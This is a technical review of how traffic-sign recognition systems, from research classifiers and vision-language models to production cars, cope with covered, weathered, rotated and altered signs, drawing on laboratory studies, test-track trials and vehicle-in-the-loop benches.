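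A classifier without special training was right on 90.1% of photographs of naturally weathered signs. An error rate of about one in ten is serious for road signs, but it is far below the near-total failure in the search. The search shows that misleading damage exists, but it doesn't measure how often rain and sunlight produce it.

The damage looked plausible to 32 volunteers, who rated it 3.66 out of 5 for realism, against 4.17 for pictures of real signs. A printed 50 km/h sign with such damage also misled a classifier in indoor and outdoor photographs, but the team showed only example pictures and gave no failure rate. Unlike a sticker, fading or cracking usually leaves some trace of a digit, which a classifier can learn to use.

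### Why weather and blur tests say little about covered signs

Standard robustness tests mostly degrade the whole picture. CURE-TSD, a well-known example for traffic signs, contains 5,733 videos. In *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) describe how they made it by adding 12 effects at five strengths to 49 real and 49 computer-generated videos. The effects are rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkening, overexposure, two kinds of blur, noise, loss of colour, video-coding errors and a dirty lens.

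Severe conditions lowered precision by 0.17 and recall by 0.28 on average. These figures describe the four best entries of 2017, the best of which reached a recall of only 0.32 over the whole test, so they are a poor guide to current detectors. For those entries, bad pictures increased missed signs more than false detections. The effects that hurt recall most in the artificial videos were largely the same as in the real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.915 (1 would mean an identical order), so the simulation had some predictive value.

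None of this measures what happens when a branch hides a digit. Rain, snow and lens dirt do cover parts of a sign, but dirt on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the sign moves across it, so a sign hidden in one frame may be clear a moment later. A leaf stuck to the sign moves with it and keeps hiding the same part. The average also combines such cases with coding errors and lost colour, which don't cover any part of the sign.

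The labelling also excludes the hardest cases, because Temel and colleagues marked a sign in the real videos only if at least half of it was visible. A detector that missed a sign with 70% of its face behind a hedge lost no recall. If it found the sign, the scoring could count the detection as a false positive, because it had no label to match.

### Labelling signs that nobody can read

Leaving out heavily covered signs is defensible if a test is meant to measure only the recogniser. Lazar and colleagues propose doing this systematically, using their labels for how covered and how readable each sign is. Evaluators could then filter out signs whose defining features are hidden and separate the model's errors from cases no model could solve.

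The filter can also make a system look better than it is on the road. Suppose a route has 1,000 signs, 50 of them heavily covered, and a detector finds 98% of the others but only 20% of the covered ones. Its recall is 98% after filtering and 94% over the whole route. Both figures are correct, but the 94% reflects what a driver would experience. Publishing recall at each level of cover would let readers distinguish the model's own errors from misses caused by hedges and other obstructions.

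Pictures of unreadable signs also test whether a system guesses or withholds an answer, so filtering them out removes that test. GPT-4o gave plausible wrong answers on heavily covered signs, which suggests that this tendency to guess is worth measuring.

Applying the labels automatically is difficult. Lazar and colleagues' best labelling model recognised 92% of covered signs as covered but only 74% of clear signs as clear, so using it as a filter would discard about a quarter of the clear signs. It did worst on signs that were about 75% covered, correctly classifying only 36% of them. The researchers attribute this partly to the similarity of these signs to half-covered and fully covered ones and to the subjectivity of the human labels.

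Their main result is that the complete system missed 0.49% of signs over more than 2,500 hours of driving. They say they evaluated all objects up to 200 m away without filtering, so the figure should not be read as applying only to clearly visible signs. The system missed more signs on highways than in cities. However, they break the results down only by weather, road type and time of day, not by whether the signs were covered, so the results don't show how often the system missed signs behind hedges.

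### What training and larger models can repair

Training on artificially damaged pictures has the clearest measured benefit. When Irshad and colleagues applied common effects such as blur and noise to half of the training pictures, accuracy on signs with real damage rose from 90.1% to 93.4%. Using their generated damage instead raised accuracy to 95.4%, which removed more than half of the original errors. Common effects are therefore a reasonable start for training, even though they are a weak test of covered signs.

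The same kind of training raised accuracy when a program had searched for the damage, from 4.6% to 50.7% on one test set and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the other. Accuracy on clean signs did not fall, and on the first set it rose from 96.5% to 98.0%.

Cleaning the picture before classification had a bigger drawback. A diffusion model, which removes noise from an image step by step, raised accuracy on the searched damage from 3.5% to 52.5% in the first test set but lowered accuracy on clean signs from 96.2% to 91.7%. In the second set, accuracy on clean signs fell from 99.7% to 86.4%. Most signs on most roads are presumably legible, so the loss would affect a car far more often than the gain.

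In *Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning*, Dineley, Natalia and Sudirman apply the training approach to signs behind leaves, trees and graffiti. Bayzidi and colleagues likewise suggest adding stickers to training pictures, but they did not try it. Such pictures need careful labels. If an artificial leaf hides the whole 3 and the label still reads "30", training rewards the network for guessing from the zero. A better label would be "speed limit, number unreadable".

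Part-based recognition identifies a sign's outline, border and digits separately and accepts an answer only if the necessary parts are present. Bayzidi and colleagues propose a simple version in which a system may report 30 km/h only if it detects a 3. On their stickered sign, this rule should turn many misreadings into missed signs, which is safer if the car then falls back on a map. The rule would not help the system read the limit, and they did not measure its benefit.

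Splitting the task into stages is not enough to get this benefit. One GPT-4o set-up in the British-sign experiment passed each picture through a vision specialist, a specialist for text and symbols, and a third that combined their reports. It averaged 3.41 out of 10, compared with 4.94 for a single prompt and 5.33 for one model asked to reason step by step. Noe and colleagues found that the three-specialist chain performed worst at every level of visibility. This isn't a proper test of part-based recognition, because none of the specialists was trained on separate parts of signs.

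Larger networks helped a little in the sticker study. With stickers placed to mislead each network, ResNet-18 got 8.6% right and the much deeper ResNet-152 got 19.5%. Two networks from an older family, VGG, got 36% and 39% with only 16 and 19 layers, so depth alone does not explain resistance to stickers.

Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images, also has a modest measured effect. To test how well networks judge how much of a sign is covered, Lazar and colleagues compared an adapted version of DINOv2, a pretrained image model, with a network trained from scratch. The adapted model correctly identified the level of cover for 63% of signs with a quarter of the face covered, against 52% for the other network. At 75% cover, the shares were 36% and 28%. For completely covered signs, the network trained from scratch did better, with 68% against 59%.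 A model that judges cover well may still be unable to read the visible part of a sign.

### Pasted rectangles compared with leaves, poles and vans

A pasted cover can confuse a network simply because it looks pasted. Bayzidi and colleagues therefore matched the brightness, contrast and blur of their digital stickers to each picture. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, also kept their digital shadows, light patches and obstructions physically plausible. A flat opaque rectangle lacks this realism, so part of the drop in recognition it causes may come from its strange appearance. Such a test could also underestimate the effect of real foliage, if a neat block disrupts recognition less than leaves do.

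A rectangle covering 30% of a sign can hide a whole digit, while leaves covering the same area have gaps, so they may leave part of every stroke visible but interrupt the outline in many places. Leaves would therefore probably make classification easier and detection harder than a rectangle does, but experiments that use only rectangles can't test this. Leaves also move in the wind and may expose different strokes in successive frames, which gives a system that combines frames more information than a sticker does.

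A pole hides only a small part of a sign, and soon stops blocking it as the car approaches. For example, a 60 cm sign might stand 3 m to the right of the camera's path, with a 10 cm wide pole 5 m in front of it. If the pole hides the centre of the sign when the car is 40 m away, it appears half a metre to the side of the centre at 20 m, and the whole sign is visible. A test using only the picture from 40 m would record a failure that the car still has time to correct.

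A parked van, by contrast, leaves a sign partly covered only briefly. In the earlier geometric example, the van hides the sign completely until the car is about 17 m away, and the sign is fully visible from about 14 m. At 50 km/h, the car covers those roughly 3 m in less than a quarter of a second, or about seven frames at 30 frames a second. Pictures with 80, 50 or 30% of a sign visible represent only those frames.

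## Laboratory experiments with tilted and turned signs and objects

Covering a sign removes information, but tilting it leaves all of its pixels visible and turning it moderately leaves most of them. Experiments that change only the angle therefore mainly test what a recogniser has learned. The best-controlled experiments used ordinary objects, so their results only partly apply to signs.

### Early tests with vehicles and household objects

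In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the image classifier Inception-v3 on pictures of 30 computer-modelled objects, including a school bus and a street sign. The classifier was right 83% of the time on ordinary upright views, made by turning each object in steps of 30 degrees. In random poses, it correctly named the median object in only 3.09% of pictures.

The random poses changed each object's distance and position as well as its angle, so angle doesn't explain all of the sharp drop in accuracy. The team then started from poses the classifier had recognised and changed one thing at a time. A new random turn about the vertical axis caused an error in 69% of cases, a new sideways roll in 81%, and a new distance also in 81%. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. This doesn't show that the classifier would misread a sign leaning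 by 8 degrees, because the starting poses came from the random set and many were probably strange already.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph household objects in 50 rotations, from three camera positions and in four kinds of room, and kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object. On the 113 kinds that also occur in ImageNet, the standard test collection of the period, six classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. People scored about 95%.

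One classifier's accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 between the best and worst camera positions. The true gaps are probably smaller, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings from best to worst within each class before averaging, which produces some gap even by chance. Clutter also lowered accuracy. When Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, cropped the pictures to the object, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%, although their angles were unchanged.

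### What newer models can and can't do

The ObjectNet gap has since closed for at least one model. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes an image model that scored 88.2% on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet and 85.4% on ImageNet itself, without special training for either test. The ObjectNet test has far fewer classes than ImageNet's 1,000, so the higher ObjectNet score doesn't mean that odd angles are now easier than normal ones.

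In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) isolated rotation more cleanly by rendering 51 objects without a background, both upright and in unusual poses. They offered two possible names for each picture.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
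| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the vision networks had lost most of their ability. The selection was somewhat biased against them, because 45 of the 96 rotated pictures were ones that a similar network had already got wrong. But the five networks still averaged only 80% on the other 51. Small rotations did little harm, and every network got between 91 and 100% right when objects were within 10 degrees of upright. Gemini almost matched people in 2024, so the weakness is not a fixed property of such models.

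Judging how far an object has turned is harder than naming the object. This matters for attribution because the direction a sign faces is a clue to which road it applies to. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models on objects that had turned about their vertical axis, as a sign does on its post. On average, the models noticed the turn in 87.8% of cases, and the strongest were nearly perfect, but accuracy fell as the questions required more precise angles. The models contained some of the information about the angle, since a simple formula fitted to their internal signals answered a question about the approximate angle much more accurately than the models did.

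*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. Given two pictures of an object rotated 15 degrees between them, the model named the direction correctly only when the object had turned to the right. When the object had rotated downwards, the model answered "up" and explained that the top was visible.

Models have particular trouble with images rotated by a quarter turn. In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified upside-down photographs more than 70% of the time, but all the models had difficulty telling a clockwise quarter turn from a counterclockwise one. Those two turns would make an arrow sign point in opposite directions. In a single example from *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Google's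 Gemma-3 correctly described a herder with horses up to a rotation of 60 degrees, but at 90 degrees it described a man lying on his back beneath a dog's face.

The underlying image model also matters. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well models mark which pixels belong to an object. At extreme viewpoints, CLIP and DINOv3 held up fairly well, while SigLIP2 and TIPS deteriorated badly. Robot-control models built on vision-language models can be even more fragile. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which their success rate fell from over 90% to below 30% after the camera position changed. That figure is a poor guide to reading signs, however, because controlling a robot arm requires locating objects precisely.

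### Cropped signs

Tests on cropped signs are much more reassuring. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two networks on rotated pictures from the German benchmark. Each network classified at least 93.9% of the pictures correctly at every rotation tried.

Both networks had trained on pictures tilted by up to 15 degrees either way, and Berghoff and colleagues suggest that such training partly explains which changes a network tolerates. Their summary gives only one rotation score per network, so it doesn't show the angle at which recognition fails. They recommend plotting results against the size of the change, which would show that angle.

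A sign on a bent post usually has other problems too, such as dirt or an off-centre position in the box. Berghoff and colleagues found that combining two changes usually did more harm than either alone: 94.7% of pictures survived shifting and 93.0% survived rescaling, but only 85.5% survived both together. Other studies don't test angle at all. For example, *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* leaves rotation and perspective to future work.

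Cropping may also hide part of the problem with turned signs. The sign in the earlier example, turned by 60 degrees and 40 m away, fills a box 9 pixels wide and 18 high. If the software stretches that box to a square before classification, the ellipse becomes a circle again and the digits, though blurred, regain their normal proportions. Classification is then easier than detection, which required finding a narrow ellipse in the street.

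Tilt has the opposite effect on square signs. The smallest upright box around a square sign tilted by 30 degrees is 37% wider than the sign, whereas the box around a round sign stays the same size. After scaling, the square sign therefore appears at only 73% of its usual size, with background in all four corners.

### Signs in full scenes

There is less evidence from whole scenes. Alcorn and colleagues ran YOLOv3, an object detector of the time, on their computer-modelled street sign. It found and correctly labelled the sign in 31 of 36 upright views at different turn angles (86%). It was right on 25% of 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misread. Neither figure estimates accuracy on real streets, because both tests used a plain background and the second used only poses chosen for their difficulty. *A challenging case for traffic sign detection*, a post on the forum of the street-photo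 platform Mapillary, shows a real upside-down sign that Mapillary's software had misidentified, a mistake the user who posted it found understandable.

*SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) looks the most like a before-and-after test of these experiments. In its system, a vision-language model describes a sign in words, a search finds the five closest descriptions in a database of 303 official Ohio designs, and a language model chooses among them. The system was right on 95.58% of clean images of the designs, averaged over five runs, but its average fell to 82.45% on pictures from a camera in a vehicle.

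The 13-point drop can't be attributed to real viewing angles alone, because other conditions changed too. The vehicle pictures had complex backgrounds and varied lighting, and some contained several signs. They also showed 181 signs of only 20 types, whereas the earlier set had one picture of each of the 303 designs. If those 20 types are harder to describe than the average design, accuracy would fall even if every sign squarely faced the camera. With 181 signs, there is also a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points either way.

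In the search step, the closest description was the right one for 88.65% of the clean designs but only 63.44% of the road signs. The right design was among the top five for 99.80% of the clean designs and 96.45% of the road signs, so the descriptions of the road signs were evidently less precise but not completely wrong. To measure the effect of angle, the team would have to photograph the same signs at the same distance and in the same light, turning them in steps.

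SignRAG can identify a speed-limit sign correctly without reporting the limit a driver needs, because its database describes a limit of 50 as a "two-digit number". It is also too slow for use in a car. An answer took 3.99 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 55 m in that time.

### Why a recogniser can't ignore rotation

An obvious cure would be a recogniser that gives the same answer at every angle. Mathematicians call this invariance. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, write it as

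f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

where x is the picture, t a change such as a rotation, T the set of changes to ignore, and f the recogniser. For a photograph of a dog this is what one wants. For the blue arrow discs, whose meaning changes with a quarter turn, it is a disaster, because the formula forces the recogniser to give "turn right" and "ahead only" the same name. With equal numbers of left, right and ahead arrows, it could be right at most a third of the time.

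| Sign | Tilt | What it then resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right (straight arrow) | 90° anticlockwise | Ahead only |
| Keep right (arrow down and to the right) | 90° clockwise | Keep left |
| Keep right | 45° anticlockwise | Turn right (straight arrow) |
| Warning triangle | 60° either way | Outline of a give-way sign |

Tilting a warning triangle by only 60 degrees gives it the same outline as turning it upside down, because an equilateral triangle looks the same after every 120 degrees of rotation. It then has the outline of a give-way sign, although a give-way sign has no symbol inside. A classifier with enough pixels can use the symbol to distinguish them, but this may not help a detector that relies on outline and border colour. Rotation is less risky for other signs. An upside-down 60 speed-limit sign looks like "09", which isn't a speed limit, and a bent arrow never becomes a straight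 one.

How much tilt a recogniser should tolerate therefore depends on the sign. For the pairs in the table, the halfway points lie between 22.5 and 45 degrees, and a sign tilted beyond its halfway point looks more like the wrong sign than the right one. An arrow disc that has slipped on its post by the full angle between the two signs can look identical to a correctly mounted disc with another meaning, so no classifier can tell them apart from the cropped image alone. The road layout or a map might help, since "ahead only" makes little sense at a T-junction.

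Vision-language models also have this problem, even though they are good at reading. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested them on 68 pairs of pictures, some of them icon-like, whose meaning can change when turned upside down. The models could recognise the turned picture when shown it, but could not reliably predict it from the original. A system needs that second skill to work out which sign a slipped sign was originally.

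### Rotated training pictures, straightening and repeated views

Adding rotated copies to the training pictures is the simplest remedy and is reasonably safe for small angles. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) limits the rotation of German signs to a 20-degree range, and Berghoff and colleagues stopped at 15 degrees either way. Both stay below the smallest halfway point of 22.5 degrees. Berghoff and colleagues tested mirror flips only on signs that keep their class when flipped. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) describes spreading rotations and other distortions about equally over ten classes, four of which are arrow signs. This does no harm at small angles, but raising the limit for all ten classes would teach the network wrong labels for the arrows.

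Experiments with other objects suggest that such training may not help much with objects outside the training set. Alcorn and colleagues added odd poses of their 30 objects to a classifier's training set, and its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On new objects of the same kinds, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what those particular buses and benches look like from odd angles. Abbas and Deny's *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that collecting enough photographs of objects in odd poses is very hard, and that rendering them would require a huge library of good 3D models.

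Signs should be an easier case on both counts. Two 60 speed-limit signs look nearly identical, while two buses may look quite different. Signs are also flat, so software can warp their official designs to any angle without a 3D model. But the warping has to include perspective. According to Ollikka and colleagues, networks trained on rotated images coped well with rotation in the picture plane but still had trouble when the object turned in depth.

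A network can also straighten the picture before classifying it. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (Haloi, 2015) describes a network with layers that estimate and apply a correction for shift, rotation and scale. The network scored 99.81% on the German benchmark, or about 24 errors, compared with 68 for the 2012 committee. Haloi also changed other parts of the network, so the straightening may not account for all of the improvement.

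Singhal and colleagues straighten images without retraining. Their method generates several versions of a picture and picks the one that two large image models rate as most typical. On computer-rendered objects seen from difficult viewpoints, it raised accuracy by 50% compared with a version of CLIP that had received extra training. They warn that a recogniser can give the same answer however an object is turned and still be wrong, because it may handle the chosen version badly. Arrow signs are harder still, since left, right and ahead all look typical. The search can also take 50 to 100 evaluations, which is a lot for a car with a few seconds to act.

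*RotBench* tested whether models did better when given a grid of rotated copies along with the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 15 points on quarter turns, but most models got worse.

Repeated views help with turned signs more than with tilted ones. As the camera moves from 40 m to 10 m away, its line of sight to a sign 3 m to the side swings by about 12 degrees, so it sees more or less of a turned face. Tilt stays the same in every frame, so a tilted arrow is likely to be misread the same way each time, which a majority vote can't correct. There is little direct evidence on either case. Mukhometzianov and Wang (2017), in *Review. Machine Learning Techniques for Traffic Sign Detection*, found that most studies used still images. They cite one detector that found over 99% of signs in continuous sequences, but its developers reported neither precision nor recall.

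## Test-track trials with production cars

Carmakers rarely publish how the sign recognition in their production cars works, so outsiders test it by driving past a sign and noting what appears on the dashboard.

*Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (Babić, Babić and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 17 cars from 14 brands on a campus road at the University of Zagreb. The brands' Croatian distributors lent the cars but gave no technical details of the recognition systems. Twelve cars dated from 2020 and five from 2014 to 2019, so the results may not hold for cars on sale in 2026.

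### Nine versions of seven signs

The road was 1.2 km long. The team put up new signs, 60 cm across and at least 100 m apart, on straight stretches where no vegetation covered them. Seven signs counted towards the results: speed limits of 50, 60, 90 and 100 km/h, and three no-overtaking signs. Each of the 17 cars drove past them once in each of nine scenarios, at 40 to 60 km/h, in sunny weather with no other traffic. This made 1,071 possible readings. A researcher in the car recorded what the car's display showed.

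| Scenario | Change to the signs | Correct | Misread | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 73.11% | 5.04% | 21.85% |
| 2 | Red rim covered in black | 58.82% | 5.04% | 36.13% |
| 3 | Small change to the symbol | 20.17% | 26.89% | 52.94% |
| 4 | Another small change to the symbol | 4.20% | 14.29% | 81.51% |
| 5–7 and 9 | Half the face covered, or graffiti over the symbol | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.2% |
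| 8 | Mostly white paper over the last digit or the car symbols | 33.61% | 3.36% | 63.03% |

(The combined row follows from the published totals.)

With half the face covered, the 17 cars together managed one correct reading out of 357, which appears in the paper as 0.29%.

The paper's method section numbers the scenarios with half-covered signs 5 to 7, but its results text numbers them 4 to 6. The method section must be right, because the appendix lists 17 misreadings for scenario 4, far too many for a test in which at least 98% of signs went unrecognised. The paper also reports that 21.58% of unaltered signs were missed, but 26 misses out of 119 is 21.85%.

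Babić and colleagues also sorted the changes into minor (scenarios 2 to 4), medium (8 and 9) and major (5 to 7), with average scores of 27.82%, 16.88% and 0.29%. These averages hide wide variation within the groups. Only 4% of readings were correct in scenario 4, a minor change, compared with 34% in scenario 8, a medium one. As in the laboratory experiments with stickers, the position of a cover mattered at least as much as its size.

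### Speed limits alone

The cars scored 73% on new, unaltered signs in sunshine, and much of the shortfall probably comes from cars that lacked the function to display no-overtaking signs. Seven of the 17 cars displayed no such sign in any of the five scenarios for which the appendix gives individual results, and these seven account for 21 of the 26 misses on unaltered signs.

The cars read 58 of 68 unaltered speed-limit signs correctly (85%), misread six and missed four. Ten cars got all four limits right.

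| Scenario | Correct | Misread | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unaltered | 58 (85%) | 6 (9%) | 4 (6%) |
| 2: black rim | 46 (68%) | 6 (9%) | 16 (24%) |
| 3: small change to the symbol | 18 (26%) | 32 (47%) | 18 (26%) |
| 4: another small change | 3 (4%) | 15 (22%) | 50 (74%) |
| 5: half covered | 1 (1%) | 0 | 67 (99%) |

(Speed-limit signs only, counted from the appendix, with 68 readings per scenario.)

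All six misreadings of unaltered signs came from four cars and involved signs for 90 or 100. In one case the car showed 30 instead of 90. Three of these cars also produced all six misreadings in scenario 2, again on the 90 and 100 signs, so chance is an unlikely cause. A limit of 90 or 100 is unusual on a campus road, and a car that checks its camera reading against a map might have displayed a lower one. Without technical data on the systems, nobody can tell whether these cars misread the digits or overrode a correct reading.

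With black rims instead of red, accuracy on speed limits fell from 85% to 68%. The entire drop came from four cars, which displayed nothing when the rims were black. The other 13 read 46 of their 52 speed limits correctly, one more than with red rims. Apparently only those four cars needed a red rim to find a sign.

### Small changes and wrong numbers

Small changes to the digits often made cars misread signs, and large covers nearly always made cars miss them. In scenario 3, cars misread almost half of the speed limits. Of the limits they displayed, 64% were wrong, compared with 9% for unaltered signs.

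This is probably because a small patch causes errors only in the classifier, while covering half the sign's face can also prevent the detector from finding the sign. Some of the misses may have been by design, since a driver can't tell whether the system failed to find a sign or found it but rejected an uncertain reading.

The pattern is less regular for individual signs, where the effect of a small change depended on the digits it altered. In scenario 3, 14 of the 17 cars still read the altered 50 correctly, while 13 misread the altered 90. In scenario 4, 13 cars misread the 50, and no car gave any reading, correct or incorrect, for the 60.

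The trial also had no human readers for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these misreadings a person would have avoided. In one case the team used black paper to make a 60 look like an 80 and counted any answer other than 60 as wrong. A driver who didn't know the road might well have read 80 too. The appendix marks readings as wrong without giving the number displayed. Although the 26.89% fairly measures how often altered signs led cars to display something other than the original, it is therefore a poor guide to how much worse cars read than people.

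Each car also made only one run per scenario. One car produced the only correct reading of a half-covered sign and the only correct readings of the altered 90 in scenarios 3 and 4. It may have had a better system or just been lucky, and repeated runs would have helped to tell which.

### A wrong limit or no limit

According to Babić and colleagues, a missed sign deprives the driver of information, while a misread sign may confuse or distract the driver. By that account, a misreading is worse, because a driver whose car displays nothing is no worse off than one whose car has no sign recognition.

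That argument depends on the display going blank after a miss. If a car keeps showing the last limit it read, a miss also leaves a wrong number on the dashboard. A car on a 90 km/h road that misses a half-hidden 50 sign at the edge of a village would show a limit 40 km/h too high, whereas misreading a 60 as an 80 gives an error of only 20 km/h. Showing that the limit is unknown would be safer than either error, but a system can do so only if it can detect that it may have missed a sign.

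The risk also depends on whether the misread limit is too high or too low. A limit that is too high encourages speeding, and if adaptive cruise control follows the sign, the car may speed up by itself. If the car only displays the limit, a reading that is too low is mostly a nuisance, but a car that slows from 90 to 30 on an open road could surprise the driver behind. The Zagreb appendix doesn't separate high from low readings, so it can't show how many of the errors were dangerous.

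If the function often shows wrong limits, drivers may switch it off and lose the correct readings as well. In journalists' road tests reported in heise online's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, an MG4 showed wrong limits so often that the testers had to turn the function off. A BMW iX2 made only one mistake, on a variable sign above a motorway in low sun. VOL.AT's *ÖAMTC Analysis* reports a survey by the Austrian motoring club ÖAMTC in which 65% of 190 frequent drivers had experienced malfunctions of assistance systems. That figure covers assistance systems in general, so it is weak evidence about sign recognition.

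A trial with volunteers could measure which errors drivers notice and which they follow, using a display that sometimes shows a wrong speed limit and sometimes none. Safety researchers already use this approach to study assisted driving on country roads. UDV, the accident research body of the German insurers, developed three safety-critical test-track scenarios to compare how engaged drivers remain. KFV, the Austrian road safety board, also planned track drives with volunteers, according to its *Assistierte Fahrfunktionen auf Landstraßen* (2024).

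### Cars that retain a sign after it disappears

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years to see whether manipulated signs that had defeated research models would also defeat production systems. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and manipulation, the car still displayed the sign. Results from research models can therefore overstate how easily a complete car fails, at least for manipulations designed on other software.

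Wang and colleagues suspected that one reason was memory, and they tested this separately with ordinary signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove the car past the sign's original position. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, even after a minute. For a speed limit sign, the display showed the new limit only as the car passed that position. The fourth car, which supported stop signs but not speed limits, never retained the sign.

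The three cars evidently stored the sign's position as well as its meaning. Showing a limit at the sign makes sense because the limit begins there. In an earlier road study, *Recognition of retroreflective traffic signs by a vehicle camera system* (Khrapova and Trnka, 2020), a car also displayed signs only after passing them.

Such memory lasts much longer than ordinary tracking, which typically retains a detection for no more than three seconds, according to Wang and colleagues. In slow traffic, the difference could determine whether the driver is shown the speed limit. If a car at 30 km/h reads a sign between 45 and 37 m away and a lorry then blocks the view, the car needs another 4.4 seconds to reach the sign. A tracker would have dropped the detection by then, but the stored position would remain.

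Memory does not help if a sign is never readable, as with the altered signs in Zagreb, whose paper covers stayed in place throughout the approach.

A system that remembers signs can also store false detections. Suppose it has ten independent chances to detect a sign and stores the sign after a single detection. If it misses a real sign half the time, it will miss it on all ten chances in only about one approach in 1,000. But if it also has a 5% risk of detecting a nonexistent sign on each chance, it will store a false sign in 40% of approaches. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that memory makes a system less likely to miss real signs but more likely to register false ones.

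Real systems may wait for several matching detections. Even the shortest viewing time in the experiment, one second, gives a camera many frames to compare. A good system would also let a clear reading at 20 m replace a doubtful one from 40 m. Wang and colleagues did not test such corrections because their sign never changed its number. Without such corrections, a leaf briefly crossing a digit could leave the wrong limit in memory. If the display holds that limit until the next sign 2 km away, a car travelling at 80 km/h shows it for 90 seconds.

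Wang and colleagues ran the experiments on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph (8 km/h). The cars displayed the ordinary signs in all 15 control runs. This result can't be compared with Zagreb's 85%, because the Zagreb cars drove five to seven times as fast and read four different speed limits, while Wang and colleagues used only a stop sign and a 25 mph limit.

### Complete cars in front of a screen

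Yu Yamauchi, an engineer at Mazda, writes that validating sign recognition in real vehicles takes enormous time and money (*Virtual Simulation Environment for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*). Mazda has built a simulation to reduce both. Other teams use a real car and simulate only the road, a method called vehicle-in-the-loop testing.

*Vehicle in the Loop Testing of Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a test in which a Lexus RX450h ran on rollers with its camera facing a television. The screen showed a straight road with speed limit signs for 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90 km/h and a sign ending the restriction. The simulated car moved at the speed of the rollers, and the team read the results from the dashboard. The car recognised all six signs.

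The team then put a second television beside the first to fill more of the camera's view, and the car missed the 30 sign every time they ran the test. They found no explanation for why the wider picture, which should have been more realistic, gave a worse result. Since rearranging the screens can make the car miss a clean sign, a miss on such a bench does not prove that the car would miss the same sign on a road. The team assumed, without testing this, that the car could read these signs on a real road. They present the bench as a tool for development, not as a replacement for final tests on public roads.

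In *Testing of ADAS Functions on a Steerable ViL Full Vehicle Test Bench*, Rautenberg, Piecha and colleagues (2026) describe a newer bench at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They removed the wheels of a Ford Kuga and connected its hubs to electric motors. A second camera, identical to the one behind the windscreen, filmed a screen in the luggage compartment and sent the images to the car's own software. The car could steer on the bench, and the team ran sign recognition together with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. They published no accuracy figures for signs.

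The main benefit of bench testing is repeatability, because every run can use the same images. On a track, the light changes between runs and the car's body moves a little differently each time, which alters what the camera records. Bench testers could also tilt the same sign one degree at a time to find the angle at which a production car stops reading it, a test hardly anyone would attempt outdoors.

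The bench can also cause failures. Rautenberg and colleagues warn that a car may register an implausible state, for instance because its wheels are accelerating but its body isn't, and then fail to activate a function. Screens can't match direct sunlight or the way a sign's reflective sheeting returns headlamp light. Findings for covered signs would be more convincing if a team first showed that clean signs produced the same results on the bench and on a track.

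### What a closed track leaves out

Babić and colleagues call their conditions a best case and expect accuracy to be lower on real roads. That is plausible for the camera, since the trial had no rain, darkness, traffic or worn signs. It is less certain for the complete system, because on a public road a map could supply the speed limit when the camera fails, whereas on the campus the map may have contradicted the signs.

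The paper covers were also a harsher test than much roadside vegetation. A branch some way in front of a sign may still allow one good view, which is enough for a car that stores its readings. The Zagreb result of one correct reading in 357 is therefore good evidence about covers fixed to the sign, but weaker evidence about hedges.

Signs on test tracks also stand alone. On Czech roads, Khrapova and Trnka found that one production car's camera recognised signs from 41.7 m away on average, with a range of 13 to 63 m. It recognised signs alone on a post from 44.7 m, but signs that shared a post with one other sign only from 35.6 m. At 50 km/h, a car covers the difference in about two-thirds of a second. A second sign on the post, even a clean one, can therefore leave a car less time to cope with a branch or a parked van.

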